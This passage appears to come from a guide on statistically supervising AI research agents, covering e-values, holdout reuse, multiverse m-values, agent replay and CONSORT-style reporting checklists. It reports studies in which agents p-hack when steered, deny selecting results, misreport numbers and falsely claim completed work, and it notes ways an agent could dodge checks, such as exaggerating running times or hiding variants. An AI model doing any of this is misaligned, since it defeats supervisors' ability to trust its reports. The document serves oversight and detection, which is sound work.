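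E-values remove the need for a schedule. An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet against the claim that there is no effect. If that claim is true, the bet is at best fair, so a stake of 1 is worth at most 1 on average, however long the betting lasts. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An agent that reports an effect only when the total reaches 20 can therefore check it after every question and stop when it likes, and its false-positive rate stays at or below 5%.

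In the example study, the agent could bet that the variant's true accuracy is 73% rather than 70%. It multiplies its total by 0.73 / 0.70, or about 1.043, for each new question the variant answers correctly, and by 0.27 / 0.30, or 0.9, for each wrong answer. If the true accuracy is 70%, the gains and losses balance on average. If it is 73%, the total reaches 20 after about 1,400 questions on average.

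This freedom makes a real gain harder to detect. With a budget of 1,800 questions, the bet detects a true 3-point gain about three times in four, while a single test at the end that also looks only for improvements would detect it nearly nine times in ten. The bet also depends on a reasonable guess at the size of the gain. If the variant's true accuracy were 71.5%, the typical total would hardly grow. E-values account for repeated looks at one variant but not for choosing the best of 50. An agent that runs 50 such bets on the same questions has to average all 50 totals and wait for the average to reach 20.

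### An agent with error control built in

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values to control errors across a series of different tests that an agent invents as it goes. Their system POPPER, which Fa and Culjak cited, starts from a broad hypothesis, such as that a certain gene regulates the production of an immune protein. One agent proposes a measurable implication of the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no such relationship. It sees the column names in the available datasets but none of the data. A separate language-model check discards proposals that have little bearing on the main hypothesis. Another agent then writes code, runs the test and returns a p-value.

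POPPER converts each p-value p into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1 / α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. If α is 10%, the product must reach 10.

In an example about the gene ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third could not run, and the fourth, with a p-value of 0.00047, brought the product to 30.78. These figures fit a κ of 0.5 and imply that the failed test halved the product, as a p-value of 1 would have. This penalty is sensible because an agent could otherwise let an unpromising test crash without lowering its total. However, the conversion from p-values to e-values is strict, and a single test would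 need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10 by itself.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test must also be true. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so they must not design a test after looking at its data. The decision to stop must depend only on the evidence so far.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from published research in six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune proteins. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of the datasets, which destroyed any real relationship. The permitted false positive rate was 10%.

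| False-positive rate | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values, in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER detected between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists who worked on the interleukin-2 hypotheses had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long. The group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

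The relevance check matters as much as the e-values, because without it a real but irrelevant pattern would count as support. It is also the part that depends most on judgement. The language model rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%. Results also varied by model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 genes was 78%. Newer models may well do better, but the formula cannot protect against an agent that reports wrong p-values. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of failure, at 36%.

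The shuffled data also made the test easier than real research. Shuffling removes confounding, where two things correlate because both depend on a third. In real data, a gene's activity may correlate with that of an immune protein only because both are high in the same kind of cell. POPPER's product could then grow steadily from tests that are calculated correctly but irrelevant to the hypothesis. The assumption that the agents have not seen the data is also doubtful for public datasets.

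### Test questions that an agent uses more than once

The safest remedy for the example study is the second study already planned, which tests the winning variant once on new questions (a held-out test set). Because the choice of variant did not depend on these questions, the ordinary 5% threshold applies without correction for the other 49 variants. A true gain is much more likely to pass this test than one on the old questions with a Bonferroni correction. This approach requires extra questions, and the supervisor must be sure that they have not been used before.

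People reuse test sets, and this can do more damage than the number of tests suggests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes hypotheses listed in advance, for which correction is easy, from hypotheses chosen in response to earlier results.

Suppose a test consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an agent knows none of the answers. It submits 51 sets of random guesses and learns the score of each. The best set will score about 53.6%. The agent can then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 51 sets on each question. The combined set will score about 57% on average. The p-value is about 0.00001, so the result would easily survive a Bonferroni correction for 52 tests, although the agent could still only guess on new questions. The correction fails because the last set depended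 on the scores of the first 51.

Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the agent learns about the held-out data. In their Thresholdout method, the agent works freely on its own data and submits a result to a program that guards the held-out set. If the agent's score on its own data is close to its score on the held-out data, the program only confirms this. If the two differ too much, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added. An agent overfits when it finds a pattern peculiar to its own data. The number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the agent overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. These are only rates of growth, so a supervisor can't work out from them how many queries a held-out set of 1,000 questions will support.

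Another of their methods can answer any yes-or-no question about the held-out data, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. A supervisor could apply a simple version by letting the agent submit up to 50 variants and telling it only whether each one beats the baseline at a threshold of 0.001. The supervisor would close the test set after the first "yes", so every earlier reply would be "no" and could not lead the agent to fit quirks of the test questions. The overall false-positive rate stays at or below 5%, even though the agent chooses each variant after hearing about the last. If the agent saw exact scores instead, each score would have 1,001 possible values, and a series of 50 could lead the agent to almost any variant.

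*The Generic Holdout* (2018) also returns only yes or no, and covers more kinds of hypothesis than Thresholdout does. It suggests that researchers explore on one dataset and confirm results on the guarded one before publication. The agent loses useful feedback because it cannot tell from a "no" whether a variant missed by one question or by fifty. The supervisor can make up for this by giving the agent full access to a separate development set.

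### Traces of selection across many papers

Readers who have only the published papers can't count the tests behind them, but they can check whether results bunch just past the significance threshold. Test statistics from many studies should form a fairly smooth curve, with about as many results just short of the threshold as just past it. If 200 results lie in a narrow band around the threshold and 120 of them are significant, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Authors may have adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, or journals may have rejected the near misses.

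The absence of bunching is much weaker evidence. Data Colada describes slow p-hacking as moving the p-value a little at a time, as when a researcher drops one participant after another, so it tends to stop just below 0.05. Fast p-hacking jumps between quite different analyses and can land anywhere below the threshold. In Data Colada's simulations, both kinds raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the slow kind caused bunching. An agent that tries 50 independent analyses and keeps the best will report a p-value below 0.014 half the time, well below the 0.05 threshold. Bunching tests are therefore likely to miss the form of selection that is easiest for an agent.

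In March 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham looked for p-hacking in papers written by AI agents. The opening of his post, reproduced in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026), says he collected all 651 papers that agents had written for Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a research project on the effects of public policies. The agents had used real data and worked without human guidance. Cunningham sent the papers to an OpenAI model for analysis. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter, he later retracted the headline claim about p-hacking because it came from rounding. His analysis therefore does not establish whether agents p-hack.

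Rounding can easily create bunching that looks like the result of selection. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. The ratio is 2.00, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. But the unrounded effect could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio could be between 1 and 5. When many papers report numbers with so few significant digits, results pile up at exactly 2.00 even without selection. Anyone who runs a bunching test on agents' papers should recalculate the statistics from the agents' code and data, or at least exclude results rounded this coarsely.

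Even a clean bunching test would be weak evidence that the papers were right. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that two of the project's researchers used an AI verifier to check 1,000 APE papers and found at least one severe error in 842 of them. The verifier may have made mistakes too, but the distribution of p-values wouldn't show that an agent had analysed the wrong column of a dataset.

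## Comparing one defensible analysis with the others that could have been run

A correction for repeated tests accounts for the analyses an agent ran, but not for those it could have run instead. Even if an agent preregisters one analysis, runs only that one, applies a suitable threshold and reports everything, its conclusion may depend on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently.

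Seven such decisions with three reasonable options each allow 3⁷, or 2,187, different analyses of the same data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Even a researcher who ran only one analysis might have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.

### Many teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, the organisers give the same data and question to many teams that work separately. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

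The immigration data that Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents come from another such study, by Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022). Its 73 teams produced estimates that differed even in direction. Bertran and colleagues attribute disagreements like these to an accumulation of reasonable decisions, not to error or lack of expertise. Someone who read only one team's report would have seen no sign of the disagreement.

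Many-analyst studies are rare because they take months or years to coordinate. Multiverse analysis is easier because one researcher can list the reasonable options for each decision and run the combinations, but the list includes only the options that researcher thought of. Agents make both methods much easier. In February 2026, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that anyone can now turn a paper into a multiverse analysis by asking a coding agent to replicate it and then vary the choices.

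### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used agents to study how an analyst's beliefs affect their choice of analysis. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two personas, which are short descriptions of scientists with opposing beliefs about the answer.

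Each agent (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) received one persona, the data and an instruction to analyse them rigorously. It fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its main finding. Twenty agents per persona produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions, in line with their assigned beliefs. In the immigration analyses, the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare support. A gap of 0.8 points remained.

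The human comparison covers 42 of the 73 teams because Miao and colleagues kept only those they could classify as for or against immigration. According to their methods section, they based the classification on how strongly each team had believed the hypothesis beforehand. This measures political views imperfectly, since someone can expect immigration to weaken support for welfare and still favour more immigration.

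The logs show that agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as each agent decided what to try next, and again when it picked its main finding. For example, two agents with opposing personas both found slightly negative effects in simple models and responded in different but defensible ways. The anti-immigration agent treated the effects as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained them, and added controls.

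The agent was told to approach the analysis from its persona's perspective, and each round began with an instruction to recall that perspective, so a user who mentions an opinion once might have less influence.

### What reviewers can judge from a report

Reviewers judged most of the reports sound. An AI reviewer (Codex with GPT-5.4) found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%), and this rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Three human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training rated each of 40 randomly chosen analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

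Before the AI review, however, another agent had checked each analysis and corrected its statistical inference where necessary, so the 86% applies to corrected work. The standard was also lenient, because reviewers were supposed to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently. The AI verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, only slightly more than the roughly 25 expected if two reviewers each passed three-quarters of them at random.

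Even a stricter reviewer would have struggled to notice the selection, because reviewers saw a summary of the final analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and nothing about the other 99 models. They could judge whether the analysis was acceptable, but not whether the agent had picked it because of its result.

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor much more information. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. They specified in advance which quantity to estimate, so that agents would not disagree merely because they were answering different questions. The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate output, and approved 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected runs for reasons such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

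Each agent received one of five prompts. One presented the hypothesis as plausible, one as implausible, and one as neither. The other two were requests to look for support for the hypothesis, one much more aggressive than the other. The table shows how often the auditor rejected runs under the neutral prompt and the most aggressive one.

| Model | Rejected, neutral prompt | Rejected, most aggressive prompt |
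|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% |

The auditor caught many of the runs in which agents had searched for a result, but the conclusions of the approved runs still varied with the prompt and the model. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most aggressive prompt than with the most sceptical one on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. The paper does not make clear whether these two figures cover all runs or only the approved ones. It reports that the audit narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

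The auditor was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the analyst model with the lowest overall rejection rate (18%). Sonnet may have done better work than the other models, or the auditor may have been lenient towards a familiar style.

### How much a user's opinion matters

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether an agent's conclusions shift when the user expresses a belief without asking for a particular result. Bertran and colleagues found that describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, and Alizadeh and colleagues found little effect from a similar prompt. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a working paper, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on four published papers with null or near-null results, using eight prompts across 640 sessions. Miao and colleagues summarise the findings of Asher and Bertran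 together, reporting that explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates, while standard instructions or a hint about the direction produced only modest shifts.

The repeated reminders in Miao and colleagues' own experiment may explain why stated beliefs had a larger effect there. The model may matter too, since Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, report that the newest models appear to resist this kind of steering. But even an agent that ignores its user's opinions reports only one analysis out of many, and a supervisor still needs to know whether the others would have given similar results.

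### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among those that other analyses could have produced. They define an analysis path as the full set of choices that leads from the data to a claim. The m-value, short for multiverse value, is the probability that a path without major errors would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. Unlike a p-value, which describes how the results of one analysis would vary with different data, the m-value describes how results would vary with different analyses of the same data.

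A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap estimates how one defensible analysis compares with the others that could have been run. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every model they fit, including those they would not have reported. An AI reviewer removes the analyses with major errors, and the rest form the comparison group.

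Suppose this leaves 1,000 paths, of which 30 give a result at least as high as the reported one. The one-sided m-value is 30 / 1,000 = 0.03. By default, Miao and colleagues use a two-sided version, which doubles the smaller tail:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it).

This gives 0.06 for the same 30 paths. The one-sided version suits a claim whose direction the agent specified in advance. A supervisor who wants to treat values below 0.05 as a warning should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

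The estimate also has a margin of error, which would be about 0.01 in either direction for the one-sided figure if the 1,000 paths were independent. But the paths might come from only ten agents that each fitted 100 related models. If one agent supplied 25 of the 30 extreme results, the m-value would mostly reflect that agent's modeling choices. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs instead of single models.

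For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models for roughly $100, and 4,392 of the models passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. This range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents did.

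Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that dozens of human teams had more varied ideas than one language model with three personas. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and a different model can give an unusual result without selective reporting.

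### Applying the check to the example study

In the example study, the supervisor has the saved answers from the baseline and the winning variant and wants to know whether the 3-point gain depends on how the agent analysed them.

1. Fix the question. Here it is how many more of the 1,000 questions the winning variant answers correctly than the baseline does. If the choice of variant also counted as part of the analysis, the best of 50 variants would have a one-sided m-value of 1/50, or 0.02, however good it was.
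2. Sample analyses independently. Fresh agents, built on models from at least two companies, receive the question and the saved answers but not the original report. They decide how to mark near misses, whether a refusal counts as wrong and which faulty questions to drop, and they log every analysis.
3. Screen the analyses. The reviewer sees the method and the code but not the result, so that it can't reject an analysis for giving an unwelcome answer.
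4. Locate the reported result. Suppose 1,000 analyses remain, with a median gain of 1 point, and 30 of them show a gain of 3 points or more. The one-sided m-value is 0.03, and the report should say that the gain is about 1 point under a typical analysis.
5. Find the choice responsible. If all 30 analyses dropped the questions that either system refused to answer, the supervisor can consider whether dropping them was right.

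The supervisor often learns more from the last step than from the m-value. In the immigration analyses, the choice of immigration measure affected the results most. Models that used the total share of immigrants mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. A supervisor who knows this can ask which measure fits the hypothesis better.

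A high m-value does not prove that a result is robust. A moderately negative and statistically significant estimate would have been typical of the immigration analyses, even though nearly 30% of them gave positive estimates. The supervisor should therefore also check how many analyses agree on the direction. The m-value also cannot detect whether a variant got lucky on the 1,000 questions, because every analysis uses the same questions.

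Bertran and colleagues applied the same idea more narrowly. They gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them decide whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the gaps in the description had little effect. After a study ends, a supervisor could extend the earlier two-agent test for vague plans in the same way, using many agents and the real data.

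### Whether the sampled analyses are a fair comparison

An m-value is only as reliable as the analyses used to calculate it, and agents built on one language model may all miss the same options. Miao and colleagues tested this by repeating the sampling with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values ranked the human analyses very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, and in 93% of cases they gave the same result on whether an analysis fell below 0.05. This suggests that m-values don't depend much on the choice of model, but models from different companies have probably been trained on much of the same published research, so both could miss the same option.

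The instructions can also narrow the search. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven predetermined kinds of choice. Bertran and colleagues gave more general instructions, and about a third of the 1,120 choices they recovered from the agents' work did not fit their list of expected ones. In one case, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion. A supervisor should therefore let at least some agents work without a list.

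Whoever writes the personas also influences the outcome of the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of adding an extremely anti-immigration persona, which would put more negative estimates into the comparison group. A negative result that had looked unusual could then look ordinary, even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. Someone with no stake in the result should write the personas and fix their number before sampling starts.

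The m-value can also change considerably depending on which analyses a reviewer considers defensible. Suppose a reviewer rejected 400 of the 1,000 analyses in the example study, but none of the 30 extreme ones. The one-sided m-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.05. If the reviewer instead rejected only 20 analyses, all of them among the 30, it would fall to about 0.01. In Miao and colleagues' study, even reviewers with PhD-level training often disagreed about the same analysis. The supervisor can calculate the m-value separately for each reviewer and distrust a finding that holds up only under some reviewers' screening.

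Hullman has a more basic objection to counting analyses. She asked Claude Code to reproduce one of her own papers and run a multiverse analysis on it. It finished much faster than she or a graduate student could have, but then summarised the results by how often they were statistically significant. Theorists warn against this, she explains, because the data came from one process and the many analyses run on them are not draws from a probability distribution.

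Her objection applies to the m-value too, but Miao and colleagues partly answer it by defining each m-value relative to a stated way of sampling analyses. An m-value of 0.03 means that 3% of the analyses from these agents, with these prompts and this reviewer, were at least as extreme as the original. It does not mean that the finding has a 3% chance of being right, or that the original agent cheated. A good analyst doesn't pick a method at random, so a carefully chosen analysis may well be unusual.

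Sometimes the unusual analysis is the correct one. Suppose 970 of the 1,000 analyses in the example study use a marking script that wrongly rejects any number written with a comma, and the winning variant often writes numbers that way. The other 30, in which people check the answers, show the larger gain. Their m-value is low because most agents made the same mistake, much as many brain researchers once relied on the faulty cluster formulas. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask the agent to justify its choices, and the supervisor should accept a good justification even if few other analyses agree.

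Hullman also worries that if journals or conferences required such checks, researchers would favour work that passes them. An incremental result that survives every variation might then do better than a risky new idea. She warns against confusing what people can stress-test with what is worth knowing.

### Replaying the agent on parts of the data

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a method that estimates whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if the results had looked worse. It needs neither personas nor a list of alternatives. Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt.

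The supervisor draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's final code on each, which takes little effort. It classes a subsample as favourable if the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported, and as unfavourable otherwise. The supervisor then gives fresh copies of the agent the original prompt with one subsample each, and records how often they choose the original analysis. If they choose it more often on favourable subsamples than on unfavourable ones, the agent's choice depended on the results.

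These two rates are enough to correct the p-value. Suppose the agent reported a p-value of 0.04, and the copies choose the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of unfavourable ones. If there is no effect, 4% of datasets are favourable. The agent would choose this analysis on a favourable dataset 0.04 × 0.60 = 2.4% of the time and on an unfavourable one 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of the time. Favourable datasets make up 2.4 / 26.4, or about 9%, of the cases in which it reports this analysis, so the corrected p-value is about 0.09.

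To test the method, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked four frontier agents for a compelling, defensible finding, and the agents reported a significant effect in 54% to 98% of cases. The data contained nine outcomes measured at two times. Testing all 18 and reporting the best would produce a significant result about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, so the lowest rate is not surprising. The correction reduced the rate of false findings to close to 5%.

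The agents' behaviour varied on real data. With the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. A supervisor therefore has to test an agent on the study at hand, because an agent that behaved well on other data may not do so again.

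In one set of tests, the method needed 240 fresh runs to check each original analysis. It works poorly for very open-ended requests, because the agent may never choose the same analysis twice. It also does not cover data such as time series, in which neighbouring observations depend on each other. The method relies on each copy to describe its own analysis accurately and judge whether it matches the original, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected strongly while claiming they had not.

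## Reporting checklists and what they can verify

A supervisor usually learns what an agent did from the agent's own report, and cannot check a step the report leaves out. Reporting checklists, such as CONSORT for randomised trials, are meant to prevent such omissions.

### What CONSORT requires

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of what happened to the participants. Many items cover basic facts such as the trial's location and funding. Others make it harder to hide a change of plan. Authors must:

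- define each outcome they chose in advance by the variable they measured, the way they expressed it (such as the change since the start), the way they combined patients' results and the time of measurement;
- describe important changes after the trial began, including any outcome or analysis outside the plan, and give the reason;
- report a result for every primary and secondary outcome in each group, with the number of participants in the analysis and the precision of the estimate;
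- tell readers where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

The first requirement is detailed because a loose description lets researchers choose among several outcomes. Suppose a plan names only "blood pressure" as the outcome, and the trial measures two kinds of blood pressure at three visits. The researchers could compare either final values or changes since the start, giving them 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 outcomes to choose from.

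The flow diagram shows how many participants were assigned to each group, how many received the treatment and how many were included in the primary analysis, with the reasons for any losses. If 100 patients entered each group but the analysis covers 98 on placebo and 81 on the drug, a reader can see that 19 patients on the drug are missing and ask whether they dropped out because of side effects.

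Hopewell and colleagues write that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing a trial's quality and does not recommend how to design, conduct or analyse one. For example, one item covers whether the staff who enrolled patients could see the list of upcoming treatment assignments. Researchers can satisfy it by reporting that staff could see the list, even though this would let staff steer sicker patients away from the new drug. A trial could therefore meet all 30 items and still be badly biased, but readers would have the information they need to notice.

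### Checklists for other kinds of study

| Checklist | Kind of study | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of treatments that involve an AI system | The version of the algorithm |
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that develop or test models for predicting patients' health | How well the predictions match what happened |
| REFORMS | Research in any science that draws its conclusions with machine learning | Evidence that test data did not leak into training |
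| NeurIPS paper checklist | Papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference | Error bars, or a reason for leaving them out |

*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the 11 items that CONSORT-AI added to the standard CONSORT checklist in 2020. CONSORT-AI applies when the treatment being tested is an AI system, such as one that doctors use to read scans. If an agent only analyses a drug trial, the trial falls under ordinary CONSORT.

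The NeurIPS checklist is the closest match for the example study. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) reproduces its instructions. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. The conference rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist, and reviewers consider the answers as one factor in their evaluation. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 2024 version, which has 15 questions. One covers how the authors chose their settings, but none covers how many alternatives they tried, so an agent could answer all 15 truthfully without mentioning the other 49 variants. A supervisor would do better to combine the NeurIPS checklist with the CONSORT items on outcomes, changes and participant flow.

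### Fuller reporting and better conduct

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review that provides the largest body of evidence on whether checklists work. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was significant at the 1% level for five of them. The clearest improvement was in the reporting of allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the person enrolling patients. The share of trials that described it adequately was 81% higher in endorsing journals.

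None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so journals that endorsed CONSORT may have had stricter editors. Three of the review's authors also led the development of CONSORT. On the other hand, endorsement often meant little more than a recommendation in a journal's instructions, and Turner and colleagues could not tell whether anyone enforced it. Enforcing the checklist might have a larger effect.

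Later studies found that reporting improved but remained incomplete. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to assess 21,041 trials. On average, reports met 27% of CONSORT items before 1990 and 57% after 2010. Across the whole period, only 16% of reports described how the researchers concealed assignments, and 2% gave the location of the protocol. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites a study of 356 abstracts of surgical trials. The abstracts met an average of 6.1 of 15 items before CONSORT and 8.1 afterwards.

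All of these figures measure what reports contain, so better reporting doesn't prove that the trials themselves were better. A team that concealed its assignments but forgot to mention it would fail the item, and an editor's reminder could fix that without any change to how the trial was run. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that they assessed whether a statement was present, not whether it was accurate.

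A checklist can still improve conduct if researchers read it early enough. A doctor running a trial has a reason to conceal the treatment assignments if she knows she will have to describe how she did it, and Hopewell and colleagues suggest that their checklist can help in this way. A supervisor should therefore give an agent the checklist along with the task, because if the agent first sees it while writing up, it can only change the wording of the report.

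### Turning an item into a check

Checklist items are often too broad to check as they stand, because a single item can contain several elements and a report may cover one and omit the rest. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, a dataset for assessing trial reports, therefore splits the items of CONSORT and its companion for trial protocols into 119 narrower questions.

A supervisor can do the same with the item on the primary outcome.

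1. Split the item into questions. In the example study, these would cover what counts as a correct answer, which systems the agent compares, how it combines the answers into a score, and which run it uses.
2. Name the evidence for each. The dated plan and the saved answers are good evidence, provided that the agent can't edit them.
3. Decide what counts as a failure. Any unexplained difference between the plan and the report could count.
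4. Have a script or a person other than the agent make the comparison.

Suppose the plan specified one run on the 2,000 new questions, and the agent reports the best of three. Both documents list the number of correct answers as the primary measure, so the report would probably pass a check of the whole item. Asking which run the agent used would expose the change.

Some questions have an answer in the files, while others need judgement or rest on the agent's word.

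| Question about the agent's study | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the report use the primary measure from the plan? | Files: the dated plan and the report |
| Do the saved answers produce the reported score? | Files: a fresh calculation |
| Which version of each model did the agent run? | Files: the settings and the provider's records |
| Does the link lead to the code? | Files: opening the link |
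| Are the claims in the abstract broader than the results? | Judgement |
| Does the report discuss the most serious limitations? | Judgement |
| Was a change of plan important enough to mention? | Judgement |
| Why did the agent change the plan? | The agent's word |
| Did the agent try other variants outside the recorded sessions? | The agent's word |

A supervisor can move some questions out of the last category by keeping better records. For example, if the agent can run code only on a machine that records everything, the question about unrecorded variants is largely settled.

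An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, even with recent systems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems from 15 papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed its integrity checks. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent falsely claimed to have completed work in 68. About half of the 135 submissions would therefore have misled a supervisor who asked only whether the agent had done what it promised.

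Comparing a report with its files is also difficult to automate. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 agent-written reports and their code. People confirmed at least one inconsistency in 28 of them, most often a method that worked differently from its description. One report credited an improvement to a technique that its code didn't use. The code for eight of the 28 still reproduced the reported numbers, so checking only the numbers would have missed those inconsistencies.

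Shen and colleagues also built an automated auditor, ReAgent, which extracts each claim from a report and looks for the matching code. When comparing text with code, it reached the right verdict on 78% of the reports. A checker that passed everything would have been right on 71%, because most reports were consistent. The published rates imply that ReAgent correctly flagged 23 of the 28 inconsistent reports and wrongly flagged 16 consistent ones. It could therefore help a supervisor choose which reports to read closely, although about two in five of its flags were wrong. General-purpose Codex, with the same underlying model, was right on only 42% of the reports.

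Checklist answers can also help an auditor decide where to look. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI auditor that had 30 minutes for each paper. In one case, the authors wrote in their checklist that the first stage would take six to ten hours, and they named a shorter analysis. The auditor skipped the long stage, tried the short one and found that its script was missing. When it audited the paper without the checklist answers, it noticed the same gap but didn't ask the authors to fix it. An agent could exaggerate the running time of a stage to discourage anyone from repeating it, so a supervisor should occasionally run a stage that the agent described as too slow.

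### A flow diagram for the 50 variants

The CONSORT flow diagram adapts easily to the example study, with variants in place of patients. The agent started 50 variants, left out 49 and reported one. Suppose the details were as follows.

| Stage | Variants | Reason for leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 50 | |
| Stopped early | 6 | 4 crashed; the agent abandoned 2 after low early scores |
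| Scored on all 1,000 questions | 44 | |
| Scored but not chosen | 43 | Lower score than the winner |
| Reported as the result | 1 | |

In a drug trial, leaving out patients because they did badly would ruin the comparison. Here the agent left out at least 45 variants because they did badly, which is normal in a search. The diagram does not correct for this selection, but it gives the number 50, which is needed to make the correction.

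The supervisor has to define when a variant counts as started. Otherwise, the agent can call the first 20 "preliminary" and begin the diagram at 30. A strict definition would count every variant that answered at least one of the 1,000 questions. A script can then check that the numbers add up and that the total matches the saved results.

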